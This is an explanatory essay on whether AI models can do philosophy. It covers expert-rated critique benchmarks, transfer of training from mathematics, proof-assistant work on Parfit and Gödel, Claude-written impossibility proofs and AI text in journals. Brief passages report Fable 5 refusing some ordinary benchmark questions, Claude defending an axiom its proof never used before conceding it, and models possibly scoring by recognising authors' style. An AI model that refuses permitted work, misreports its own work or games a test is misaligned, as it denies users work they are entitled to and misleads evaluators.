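### How far to trust the ratings

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the ranking compares the models with her ratings alone. A model could therefore score badly because it disagrees with one researcher. To see how much this matters, Cooper and colleagues compared her ratings with those of other experts, using a second measure that averages the differences across several dimensions. On 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, his average distance from her first ratings was 0.139, and GPT-5's was 0.208. Two other raters' scores were also closer to hers than GPT-5's were.

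For a stricter check, four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Most of the large differences shrank to 0.3 or less. The raters' initial ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and GPT-5's differed by 0.169. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because the average includes their own revised ratings.

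Some disagreements remained. One text argues that poverty doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, since only other people's interference can do that. A critic asks the reader to imagine one person born without legs and another whose government removed their legs at birth, and says it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper rated this critique 0.35 overall, while three colleagues rated it between 0.70 and 0.78. They differed over how compelling the example was, and further argument didn't settle the disagreement. Bentham's Bulldog worries about this same problem, in which careful reasoners start from different intuitions.

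The raters worked closely together, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. They also warn that a model could score fairly well by recognising from the writing style who wrote each critique, because most of the model-written critiques are weak and the long ones the team wrote are nearly always strong. If stronger models are better at recognising styles, that could explain some of their lead.

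The follow-up study is somewhat reassuring on this last point. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to predict the expert ratings. Before training, it gave 29% of the worst model-written critiques a score of at least 0.9, but only 10% of the equally bad human-written ones, which suggests that fluent writing raised its scores. After training, it gave none of them such a score. It kept most of its improvement when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it hadn't just memorised their phrasing, though some misleading clues could survive rewording.

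The training also required little data. In one experiment, training on 262 rated critiques cut the model's error on unseen critiques from 0.111 to 0.053. The model probably already had much of the ability to reason about philosophy and learned to use it, or learned the raters' standards, since so few examples are unlikely to have taught it that ability. If so, the scores of models without this training understate what they can do, and some of the competence that has carried over from other fields may not show until a model is trained to use it.

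### Models from 2026

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 are more than a year old. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in August on a larger version of the dataset with 560 positions and 1,461 critiques. According to Epoch AI, the score on this part of the index is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because even good human raters disagree, a model that judged every critique as well as possible would score about 85.

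The rated arguments make up 60% of the new index. Another 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb's problem and similar situations, such as an agent dealing with copies of itself. These questions have objectively correct answers, as Epoch AI notes, because they ask what follows from a given theory or set-up. Questions about which theory is right are in a separate section that doesn't count towards the score.

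The last 20% measures consistency. One copy of a model might estimate the probability that some philosophical claim is true, while another copy estimates the probability that this claim and a second one are both true. The second estimate should never be higher than the first. A model that broke no such rule would get full marks even if its beliefs were badly wrong, so a model can improve on this part without its beliefs becoming more accurate. Bentham's Bulldog fears that reasoning might bring only this kind of progress. Even the best models are still inconsistent and score well below full marks.

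Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the whole index, with 73.6 out of a possible 100 and a ceiling of about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100). Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of flattening. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start reaching the ceiling on the rated arguments around August 2027.

Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but even the best models are still well short of the ceiling on the rated arguments. Both tests involve philosophy, and many of the rated arguments are also about decision theory, so the gap fits the idea that models do better where answers are definite. But choosing among listed answers may just be easier than rating an argument on a scale, and a closer comparison would need tasks in the same format.

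On Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, the best models have also improved at a constant rate since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. They have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. Conceptual reasoning and general capability have therefore both grown steadily over the same period, as we would expect if general reasoning ability carries over to philosophy. However, the indexes use different scales, so we can't tell from them whether the gap is growing.

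General ability also doesn't perfectly predict the conceptual scores. Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks, but in each case another model from the same company did better on the conceptual index. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5. The two may be close in general ability, though, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 beat Fable 5 by 61 points to 60 on another general index. Fable 5 also refused some of the conceptual questions, and Cooper and colleagues used Opus 5's answers instead.

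Scores from different versions of the test are hard to compare. GPT-5's error of 0.080 and Opus 4.8's of 0.050 were measured with different prompts and sets of critiques, so the difference doesn't show that models improved by more than a third. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents (2026)*, by another team that used the dataset, warns that absolute scores under different prompts are not comparable and compares only a model's scores before and after training.

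### From mathematics to other fields

Results on the rated arguments show that better models are better judges, but not why. To find out why, researchers need to train a model on one subject and test it on others.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models and found a single general factor across ten benchmarks, meaning that models which do well on one tend to do well on the rest. Psychologists find a similar pattern in human test scores. This gives some support to the idea that ability transfers between domains, but the pattern could also arise because developers with more money train their models harder on everything. The same models still fail at some tasks that people find trivial.

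Training experiments give more direct evidence. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) gave a small model further training on logic puzzles alone, and the share of hard mathematics problems it could solve rose from 16% to 36%. Puzzles and mathematics both have checkable answers, so this shows transfer within the area where AI is already strong.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved models' performance on other subjects, whereas training them to imitate worked solutions generally did not. Imitation changed the models' internal workings more than reinforcement learning did, especially on tasks that involve little reasoning.

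This encouraging result depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

Cheng and colleagues explain this with a simplified theory in which a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that work in training more likely, and the preference spreads to other questions that the model treats as similar. In the extreme case, the model drops every other strategy on those questions and keeps the favoured ones in their old proportions. Its chance of picking a strategy that works is then

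(old probability of strategies that are both favoured and suitable) / (old probability of all favoured strategies).

Suppose a model faced with an ethical question looks for a general principle 50% of the time, looks for a counterexample 30% of the time, and compares similar cases 20% of the time. If training on mathematics leads it to use only the first two strategies, its chance of choosing a suitable one rises from 30% to 37.5% (0.3/0.8) when the question calls for a counterexample, but falls from 20% to zero when the question calls for comparing cases. If the model treats ethics as having nothing in common with mathematics, the training doesn't change these chances.

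Cheng and colleagues found some signs of this narrowing in practice. They collected sixteen answers to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model both before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's sixteen answers to that question, so training also brought out strategies that had been rare or missing.

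None of these experiments used open-ended questions as the main test. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, come closest. They trained one copy of a small model on 5,000 mathematics problems, with answers checked automatically, and another on 5,000 ordinary conversation prompts, with responses scored by a reward model. They then tested both on mathematics, code and conversation, using a language model to judge the conversation.

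Before training, the model won 4.3% of comparisons on one conversation test. Training on mathematics raised this to 29.9%, and training on conversations raised it to 61.2%. On a second conversation test, the score rose from 26.5% to 64.2% with mathematics and to 79.4% with conversations. Training on mathematics therefore produced a bit less than half as much improvement as training on conversations on the first test, and about 70% as much on the second. A model trained elsewhere on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects scored about the same as the model trained on mathematics, so more checkable material apparently doesn't close the gap.

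Transfer in the other direction was almost complete. The copy trained on conversations scored 79.2% on a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 79.8% for the copy trained on mathematics. Much of what both copies learned may have been a general habit of working carefully, which the original model could already do but seldom did.

If philosophy is like conversation in this respect, training on mathematics and code will make models noticeably better at it, but the gains will stop well before those from direct training would. Both sides of the debate could cite that result as support. But the judges in these tests rewarded helpful and pleasant answers, and Yin and colleagues used small models with little training. Training on mathematics might help philosophy more than it helps conversation, because a philosophical argument is more like a proof than most conversations are. It might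 also help less, because a language model can recognise a helpful answer more easily than a sound argument.

Researchers could run a simple experiment on philosophy itself by having a model rate the same critiques, with the same prompt, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* made similar comparisons for another type of training, so the method is practical.

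### The odds that people give

In late 2024, Will Aldred put the chance that superintelligence will be philosophically competent by default at "maybe 30 or 40%". Aldred found Dai's writings compelling and noted that o1, then the leading model, had improved much more in fields with clear right answers than in writing. At the time, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 27% chance that AI philosophical competence would be "solved" five years after artificial general intelligence arrives, though Aldred advised treating that number with some caution because the question was so unusual.

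Aldred was replying to someone who expected systems close to superintelligence to have a weaker kind of competence, namely skill at complex questions that have factual answers but that nobody can yet test. One example is whether a planned AI system would do something people would regard as terrible. Developers could select for this skill by having systems practise on similar questions with known answers. The same person made no such prediction for questions like those of metaethics, which may have no factual answers to practise on. The worry about consistent mistakes suggests a similar division, with competence carrying over most easily where some kind of test is possible.

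In a guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of about 60% that the world could build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. This is nearly twice Aldred's estimate, but the two estimates are about different events, so they aren't directly comparable.

The 60% estimate is about whether such systems are possible in principle, at any date and with any amount of deliberate effort, including schemes nobody has thought of yet. Aldred's 30 to 40% is about what happens if developers make no special effort, assuming they have already succeeded in making the AI try to do what people want.

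Bentham's Bulldog and Aldred also use different standards. Bentham's Bulldog requires the systems to find the right answers. Aldred counts a system as competent if it wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy. A system could meet Aldred's standard by being cautious about questions it can't answer. It could also find most of the right answers and still fail that standard by making one disastrous mistake.

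The estimates for competence by default and competence in principle don't share the same standard and assumptions, so one person could hold both without contradiction. For the same reason, the difference between them, 25 percentage points using Aldred's midpoint of 35%, isn't the chance that special effort makes the difference. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks that AI systems that never find the right moral answers will probably still get closer to them than people do, but gives no probability for this.

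## Formal philosophy, where part of the work can be checked

Aldred and Bentham's Bulldog give odds for philosophy as a whole. The prospects look better in formal philosophy, where philosophers use explicit axioms, proofs or probability models, and a computer can check part of their work. Besides decision theory, Strohmaier names axiomatic metaphysics and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of knowledge and belief) as promising areas. How much this checking helps depends on what a proof can settle.

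### A proof in population ethics

Population ethics is about how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Suppose a single number measures how well each person's life goes, and any life above zero is worth living. Here are three possible populations.

| Population | Who exists | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| A+ | the same 100 people at 100, plus 100 people at 20 | 12,000 | 60 |
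| B | 200 people at 70 | 14,000 | 70 |

It seems plausible that adding people whose lives are worth living, without making anyone else worse off, doesn't make things worse. If so, A+ is at least as good as A. It also seems plausible that, of two populations the same size, the one with more welfare and less inequality is better, which makes B better than A+. If we also assume transitivity, B is better than A, even though everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A.

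The same steps can be repeated from B by adding 200 people at 14, then comparing the result with 400 people all at 49. Each round doubles the population and cuts everyone's welfare by 30%. After thirteen rounds there are 819,200 people, each with a welfare of just under 1, and by transitivity this is better than the original 100 people with excellent lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. In his version, for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

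Most people feel that A is better than B, or at least that the hundred excellent lives are better than the crowd at the end. Anyone who says that A is better than B and accepts the three principles must rank the outcomes in a circle, with A better than B, B better than A+, and A+ at least as good as A. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) explains a more elaborate impossibility theorem in the same way, as a set of principles that together require each outcome in a loop to be better than the next.

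The proof shows that at least one of the four claims is false, but not which one. Any three of them make a valid argument against the fourth. Total utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of welfare, argue from the three principles that A is not better than B. The philosopher Larry Temkin instead questioned transitivity. A proof assistant would accept both arguments as valid.

### What the computer added

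Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, entered three judgements about Parfit's populations A, A+ and B into the proof assistant Isabelle: A is better than B, A+ is at least as good as A, and B is better than A+. When they added transitivity, a tool that searches for proofs derived a contradiction. Without transitivity, a tool that searches for small examples found one in which all three judgements hold.

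Parent and Benzmüller then tried weaker forms of transitivity, which they think philosophers have generally overlooked. One of these, acyclicity, forbids only loops in which every step is a strict improvement. It allows A to be better than B, and B to be better than A+, while A+ is exactly as good as A. The three judgements were consistent with acyclicity under all three definitions of obligation that they tried. Another weak form, which allows for differences too small to notice, led to a contradiction under all three definitions.

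The answer for a third weakening depended on the definition of the "best" outcomes and on whether there were finitely many possibilities. The software could confirm the contradiction only for up to seven possible worlds, so the researchers proved the general result by hand.

This contributes to the debate because someone who blames transitivity can now say which form of it to give up and which to keep. But it's still odd to hold that A is better than something that is better than A+, yet A+ is just as good as A. Parent and Benzmüller leave it to philosophers to decide whether their work makes the repugnant conclusion more or less attractive.

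Small changes to the axioms can turn an impossibility into a possibility. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) contains a theorem of each kind. The sadistic conclusion is that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. According to the first theorem, no ranking of populations can avoid both conclusions and also meet four further conditions, but according to the second, a ranking can if the four conditions are slightly different. Only the first set includes a condition about adding people with zero well-being. Someone choosing between the theorems has to decide how much that condition matters.

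### Which parts a program can check

To produce a result like Parfit's, a philosopher has to choose concepts and axioms, derive something from them, and judge whether the result matters. The main conceptual choice in the example was to treat welfare as a number that can be compared and added across people, and the axioms were Parfit's principles. The derivation took only a few lines, and the result matters because the principles are hard to give up.

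A program can check the derivation completely. It can also test axioms by showing that they contradict each other, that one of them is unnecessary, or that some example satisfies them all, but it can't show that they are true. It can do little to check concepts beyond making sure that each definition is properly formed. It may detect that a theorem follows immediately from a known one, but it can't tell whether the theorem is important.

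*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds a similar limit in mathematics. Lean provides a strong check on a derivation, but people still have to establish that the formal statement means what its author intended. This is usually harder in philosophy, where people may disagree about what "better" means.

Logicians have begun to delegate some proofs to AI. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) describes a project in which a human author set the strategy and wrote the formal statements, and Claude then wrote the proofs with some guidance on how to approach them. Most of one large part took about three weeks. The people involved saw little value in spending human time on proofs that require checking every case but no special idea.

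Even strong models still need a proof checker. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models released since late 2024 on proofs in simple logic. The models often used a step in their own proofs that they rejected when it was presented alone. Their overall plans were frequently better than their execution, a weakness that a proof checker can help with.

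### Gödel's argument for God

Computer-checked philosophy is older than today's language models. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, describe how researchers used a program called Prover9 to find an error in a theorem about Plato's Forms that a published paper had left as an exercise. Oppenheimer and Zalta used the same program on their reconstruction of Anselm's medieval argument for the existence of God and found that the argument needed only one of its three premises.

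The best-known case is another ontological argument, by the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel showed Dana Scott a brief sketch of it in confidence in 1970, as Benzmüller and Scott (2025) describe in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*. Scott soon presented a slightly modified version in a seminar, which he still finds embarrassing. Gödel's own manuscript turned up later among his papers.

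Gödel starts from an undefined notion of a "positive" property. He assumes that for every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both, and that whatever a positive property necessarily implies is also positive. It follows that every positive property is one that something could have, because an impossible property would imply its own negation, which would then be positive too. A Godlike being is one with all the positive properties. Gödel then tries to show that such a being must exist, using the further axiom that necessary existence is positive.

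The inconsistency comes from Gödel's definition of an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily implies every property the thing has. Scott added that the thing must have the essence itself. Without this addition, the property of being different from oneself counts as an essence of everything, because nothing can have it and so it trivially implies every property. Gödel also says that a thing exists necessarily only if all its essences necessarily have instances. Since this essence can't have any, nothing could exist necessarily. But Gödel also assumes that necessary existence is a positive property, which implies that something could have it, so the axioms contradict each other.

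Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2016), in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, reported this contradiction, which the theorem prover Leo-II had derived. They needed some time to turn its output into an argument people could follow. Anyone can rerun a later version of the check from the public proof file *Theory GoedelVariantHOML1*.

In *Odifreddi* (Benzmueller, 2022), an exchange on a mailing list, Timothy Chow and Benzmüller disagreed about how much people had missed. Chow called the fault a minor bug. He said that people already knew about the bug and its fix, and that the new discovery was how much damage it did if left alone. Benzmüller replied that as far as he knew nobody had reported the inconsistency before, and asked for a reference. Scott had repaired the definition decades earlier, but he did so because the addition seemed natural to him.

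The programs also confirmed that Scott's version works. Benzmüller (2022), in *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, adds that the proof needs only a weaker logic of possibility and necessity than the one critics disputed. This removed an objection to the argument without anyone having to settle the dispute about the stronger logic.

Benzmüller's experiments eventually led to a much simpler version with three axioms. They state that being different from oneself is not positive, that anything implied by a positive property is positive, and that being Godlike is positive. If a positive property had no instances, it would imply being different from oneself, which would then be positive, contradicting the first axiom. So every positive property has an instance, and a Godlike being exists. The derivation is valid, but using a program to make an argument shorter and clearer doesn't make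 its premises more believable. This proof will persuade few atheists, because its simplicity makes it easier to see how much the third axiom assumes.

### A logic problem from 1962

These programs search for proofs by following fixed rules. Language models can also suggest what to prove and how. In *Medvedev Logic is Not Decidable. It is Π⁰₁-complete. Who Would Have Guessed?*, Pawlowski (2026) used language models to settle an old question in philosophical logic. The question was whether the logic Yuri Medvedev introduced in 1962 is decidable, meaning that some program can always tell whether a given formula belongs to it.

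Pawlowski set out to prove that a program can decide which formulas belong to Medvedev's logic, using AI for much of the search. When partial results began to suggest the opposite, Pawlowski instead proved that no such program exists. The proof takes any finite set of square tiles, with rules about which may be neighbours, and builds a formula that fails to belong to Medvedev's logic exactly when the tiles can cover a rectangle whose opposite edges also match. Earlier work had shown how to design tiles that can do this exactly when a chosen computer program eventually stops. A method for deciding Medvedev's logic would therefore determine whether any given program stops, which is known to be impossible.

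The AI systems came up with the idea of using tiles, the first construction and the proof sketches. Pawlowski then reconstructed, revised and clarified the argument and, with more help from AI, produced a Lean version of everything up to the final section, which relies on standard results about computation.

In 2022 Benzmüller thought that computer-assisted philosophy still required both a specialist in the subject and a logician skilled with theorem provers, and hoped that the need for such a logician would gradually decrease. Pawlowski's project suggests that this is happening, because Pawlowski, though a logician, reports only basic knowledge of Lean and had never put together a project of this kind before.

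Whether Pawlowski's result is a counterexample to Strohmaier's remark that AI has not solved any philosophical problems depends on whether philosophical logic counts as philosophy. The result is directly connected to the logic of questions, which interests philosophers of language. But Medvedev's logic was already precisely defined, so nobody had to choose new axioms or persuade anyone that they were plausible. The result is good evidence that AI's mathematical ability extends to the technical parts of philosophy, but weaker evidence about its ability in the rest of philosophy.

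### Three proofs by Claude

In 2026, Michael Dickens tried something closer to Parfit's kind of work. He thinks AI will probably be bad at most philosophy compared with more measurable skills, but considers proofs a promising exception. In his view, few of the famous proofs in moral philosophy are mathematically difficult. The hard part is finding a set-up that leads to something new, and a model can try many set-ups quickly. In three sessions, he asked Claude for a new impossibility proof, giving it different guidance each time.

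The first proof was about the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's theorem that every theory of population ethics has at least one counterintuitive consequence. Claude argued that being uncertain which moral theory is right doesn't let us avoid such consequences. Dickens found this somewhat interesting but intuitively obvious.

The second concerned a view that values both total welfare and relieving individuals' most serious complaints. Claude concluded that such a view either violates transitivity or reduces to a single scale. Dickens thought this uninteresting because the conclusion followed from the definition of relieving complaints alone, which made the part about total welfare irrelevant.

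In the third proof, Claude gave five reasonable requirements for a well-behaved AI agent and argued that no agent could meet them all. The result was a trivial special case of a theorem the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970, about a conflict between individual liberty and giving everyone what they prefer. Claude had noticed this without being asked, and had also noticed the problem with the second proof.

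All three verdicts are about whether the results matter. Dickens checked the proofs only quickly for correctness, and they passed. His trial was very small, and he didn't specify the model. He suggested having many copies write dozens of proofs while another model discards the trivial ones. This seems feasible, since Claude could already recognise two of its own failures.

A philosopher who replied to Dickens thought the proofs were pretty bad, and looked more closely at how they were written. Arrhenius's theorem applies to any ranking of populations, so it obviously still applies to a ranking that people reach after allowing for their uncertainty. Claude made this point, but only after introducing an extra axiom that the proof never used. It nearly admitted this, then defended the axiom, and finally admitted that the proof didn't need it.

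Another of Claude's axioms was about populations that differ "by at most some fixed bounded amount", which, as far as the philosopher could tell, excluded nothing. The axiom also contained an "e.g.", which doesn't belong in a formal axiom.

This was the same person who found language models surprisingly bad at formal philosophy, including at following arguments and understanding what a view implies, and who partly blamed their training text. Pawlowski's success suggests the comment was too pessimistic about deriving results, at least when an expert is in charge and uses the strongest models. The comment may still be right about understanding views, which matters more when there is no established problem to work on.

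A proof assistant would have caught some of these faults. A formal condition can't include an "e.g.", and theorem provers can show which axioms a proof used, as they did for Gödel's argument. But a proof assistant would have accepted a correct version of the third proof, even though Sen had already made the point.

### Right answers and attitudes

Decision theory has the same division, in a form researchers can test. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar situations. Like the later Conceptual Reasoning Index, it separates questions with right answers from questions of attitude, on which experts disagree.

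One question of the first sort is how accurate the predictor must be for evidential decision theory to recommend taking only the closed box. This theory recommends the choice that would be the best news about the outcome. If p is the predictor's accuracy, the expected value is 1,000,000p dollars for taking one box and 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p) dollars for taking both, so the theory recommends taking one box whenever p is above 0.5005. People who reject the theory can do this calculation as well as its supporters can, but whether to follow the theory is a question of attitude.

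Oesterheld and colleagues found that models which did better on the questions with right answers also tended to favour evidential decision theory. The better models may have recognised something true, but they may also agree because they learned from similar text and had similar training, so the correlation doesn't show that the theory is right. Those models are old now. Claude Fable 5's 98% on the later set of multiple-choice questions suggests that the questions with right answers are nearly solved, but that score doesn't measure whether a model is right to favour one decision theory over another.

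Researchers can also separate the two kinds of question within a single problem. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025) uses diagrams that the philosopher David Lewis popularized in debates about causation. Each diagram shows imaginary neurons that can make one another fire or stop one another from firing.

In one standard case, neuron C makes D fire, and D makes E fire. Neuron A would have made E fire through B, but C blocks B. Most people say C caused E to fire, yet E would have fired without C, because nothing would have blocked B. This is a problem for the simple theory that a cause is something without which the effect wouldn't have happened.

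Vervoort and Nikolaev described 25 diagrams in words and asked models whether the last neuron fired and what had caused the outcome. Anyone can answer the first question by following the rules. GPT-4 answered it correctly for 23 diagrams but identified the causes fully correctly for only 13. Identifying causes is harder partly because a full answer has to include everything relevant, while a guess at a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right. Even so, the difference is in the direction someone expecting a lag would predict.

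They tested newer models in February 2025, asking only for the earliest causes and for short answers.

| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 11 | 12 |

All of these models are out of date, and Vervoort and Nikolaev had no good explanation for o3-mini's poor result. They suspected that people would find it hard to match the better scores, but they didn't test anyone.

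The answer key is also open to question. For diagrams from a standard book on causation, the researchers used its authors' intuitive verdicts, and for the rest they used their own. They also checked that every answer agreed with a new definition of cause, but they had developed that definition by testing candidates on these same diagrams. Roughly, something is a cause under their definition if the effect would not happen without it, provided that whatever it blocked stayed blocked. In the example, if C doesn't fire and B stays silent, E doesn't fire either, so C counts as a cause.

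They regard this definition as their main result, though they accept that it may seem artificial and that one more diagram might force them to change it. Williamson would probably worry about overfitting. A program could apply the definition to thousands of new diagrams, but somebody would still have to judge whether the results were right.

### Whether this narrows the gap

AI systems already help with derivations in philosophical logic, and their record in mathematics suggests they will soon be better at them than any philosopher. The gap in this part of philosophy should therefore shrink, if it hasn't already closed. It is less clear how much of philosophy this covers. The philosopher who replied to Dickens guessed that perhaps 10% of analytic philosophy papers contain some kind of proof, and even those include choices that nobody can prove correct.

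Benzmüller and Scott recall Leibniz's hope that a universal symbolic language would let people reason about metaphysics and morals much as they do in geometry. Geometers later found that they could replace Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and get other consistent geometries. They could not prove which one described physical space, so physicists had to use measurements. Population ethics may also end up with several consistent theories, and it's hard to see what anyone could measure to choose between them.

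Faster derivation can still improve the choice of axioms. If Russell was right that people judge first principles by their consequences, a philosopher who can see those consequences in minutes has better evidence about whether to accept a principle. Ten principles have 1,024 subsets, and AI systems could try to work out which subsets are consistent and what each implies, which nobody could do by hand for every debate in ethics.

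This would help most where people disagree because they haven't noticed what their views imply. It would help much less with someone who has seen every consequence of the three principles and still can't decide whether to accept a world of 819,200 people whose lives are barely worth living. AI would bring philosophers to such choices sooner, but its advice about them would be no easier to check.

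## Whether experts can tell machine philosophy from professional work

When no program can check a philosophical argument, readers have to rely on expert judgement. One way to compare AI with professional philosophers is to show experts unsigned work by both and ask which is which, or which is better. Researchers have tried this on a small scale. Philosophy journals now do something similar unintentionally, because some of the papers they receive are partly or wholly the work of AI.

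### The Dennett experiment

In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser published an experiment comparing a language model's answers with those of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher best known for his work on consciousness and free will. They further trained GPT-3, a model OpenAI had released in 2020, on Dennett's writings, then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. One was whether anyone could ever build a robot that has beliefs.

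For each question, the researchers collected four answers from the model, discarding any that failed mechanical criteria, such as being too short, but not choosing the best. Participants saw these four alongside Dennett's own answer and tried to identify his, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work tried to pick out his answers to ten questions from answers written by a machine. They chose correctly 51% of the time, though the researchers had predicted 80%. On two of the questions, they chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own. 302 philosophy blog readers did about as well as the experts, while 98 ordinary participants, who had to say which answer came from a real philosopher, did little better than chance.

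The experts picked Dennett's answer 51% of the time. The other 49% of their choices were split among four machine answers, an average of about 12% each, so they picked Dennett's answer about four times as often as a typical machine answer. If the experts either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed at random among all five, then k + (1 − k)/5 = 0.51, where k is the share of cases in which they recognised it. This makes k about 39%.

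GPT-3 was far weaker than the models people use now, and nobody would have called it a competent philosopher. Yet in the experiment, people who knew a famous philosopher's work well often mistook GPT-3's answers for his. Imitation was easier because the answers were short and GPT-3 had only one writer to copy, but the result still indicates that sounding like a professional philosopher takes much less ability than reasoning like one.

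### Three years of blind ratings

In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked sixteen participants to judge the quality of answers rather than who wrote them. Over the three-year study, the participants drew sharper boundaries around philosophical thinking as they got to know AI better. Each year they also proposed questions they thought would best separate human answers from AI answers. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one of the questions, and an OpenAI model answered all of them. The participants then scored the unsigned answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

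| Year | Model | Model's average score | Professors' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model scored higher on all six qualities. Its lead was largest for coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 against 3.6). In interviews, the same participants insisted that AI lacked originality. One said that when AI attempts synthesis, it merely splices concepts that don't often appear together, so the result sounds novel but follows no coherent line of thought.

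Weinberg suspects the contradiction comes partly from moving the goalposts and partly from real reflection on what the participants value in philosophy, such as lived experience and a willingness to question their own concepts. If the reflection was real, the scoring scheme the participants had designed themselves left out something they cared about.

The model's win is less impressive than it looks in the table. When the study began, nine of the sixteen raters were students and only four were professors, and a few later dropped out. The human average for each year rests on eleven answers, so a lead of 0.2 for originality could easily be due to chance. Participants received 40 yuan a year, or about six dollars, which gave the professors little reason to polish their answers. Quickly answering a stranger's question is also not what professional philosophers do best.

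Scoring a finished answer also doesn't show how its author would handle a new objection. One participant tested this in 2025 by deriving an absurd conclusion from a model's argument about free will. The model returned to its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory to fill space. However, GPT-4.5 did not use extended reasoning, and developers have since released much stronger models. If the study were repeated today, the model would probably win by more and might also handle the objection better.

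### AI text in philosophy journals

Both experiments used short answers. In *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, Noichl (2026) ran thousands of whole papers through MELD, a program that detects AI writing. MELD's developers trained it on texts they knew to be written by humans or by AI. It gives each text a score, and the user decides how high the score must be for the text to count as AI-written.

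Noichl set this threshold separately for each source of papers, so that 1% of the source's papers from 2021 and 2022 exceeded it. Nearly all of those were false positives, because ChatGPT was not released until November 2022. By 2026, around 12% of published philosophy exceeded the threshold.

The threshold itself produces some of that 12%. If s is the true share of AI text, h the share of AI text that the program catches, and f the share of human text that it flags by mistake, then the observed share is sh + (1 − s)f. Rearranging gives

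s = (observed share − f) / (h − f).

On its developers' own test, MELD caught 99.7% of AI texts at this false alarm rate, which would put the true share at about 11%. But Noichl suspects that it does less well on the newest models. If it caught only 70% of their output, the true share would be about 16%. The 11% estimate could also be too high. If human authors have picked up phrases from chatbots, so that MELD now flags 4% of purely human text, the true share would be closer to 8%.

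The estimate also covers AI use of any kind. A philosopher who works out an argument in Mandarin and has a model translate it counts the same as one who asks a model for a whole paper. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) therefore uses the phrase "some AI assistance", which is more accurate than "AI-generated". It also notes that the figure depends on the detector and the threshold.

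The 12% estimate for published work mainly reflects papers from online archives, and the rate at the best journals could be quite different. Noichl took 196 papers from *Philosophers' Imprint* and 372 from *Ergo*, both well-respected journals, and tens of thousands from two online archives. The estimate uses about 12,000 papers, so at most 568 of them, or about 5%, came directly from the two journals.

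Scientists seem to use AI for writing at least as much as philosophers do. Weinberg (2026), in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations*, reports on a working paper that found AI writing in 29% of American science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026. The lower figure for philosophy may mean that philosophers find AI less useful, but one study covered dissertations and the other journal articles, and they measured AI writing in different ways.

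These figures show that AI text often gets through peer review, which would be surprising if referees could always recognise it and always objected to it. But the figures don't measure quality, and journals publish only the papers that they accept. Strohmaier says journals also receive large numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality. To compare AI papers with human ones, an editor would need to know what share of each the referees rejected.

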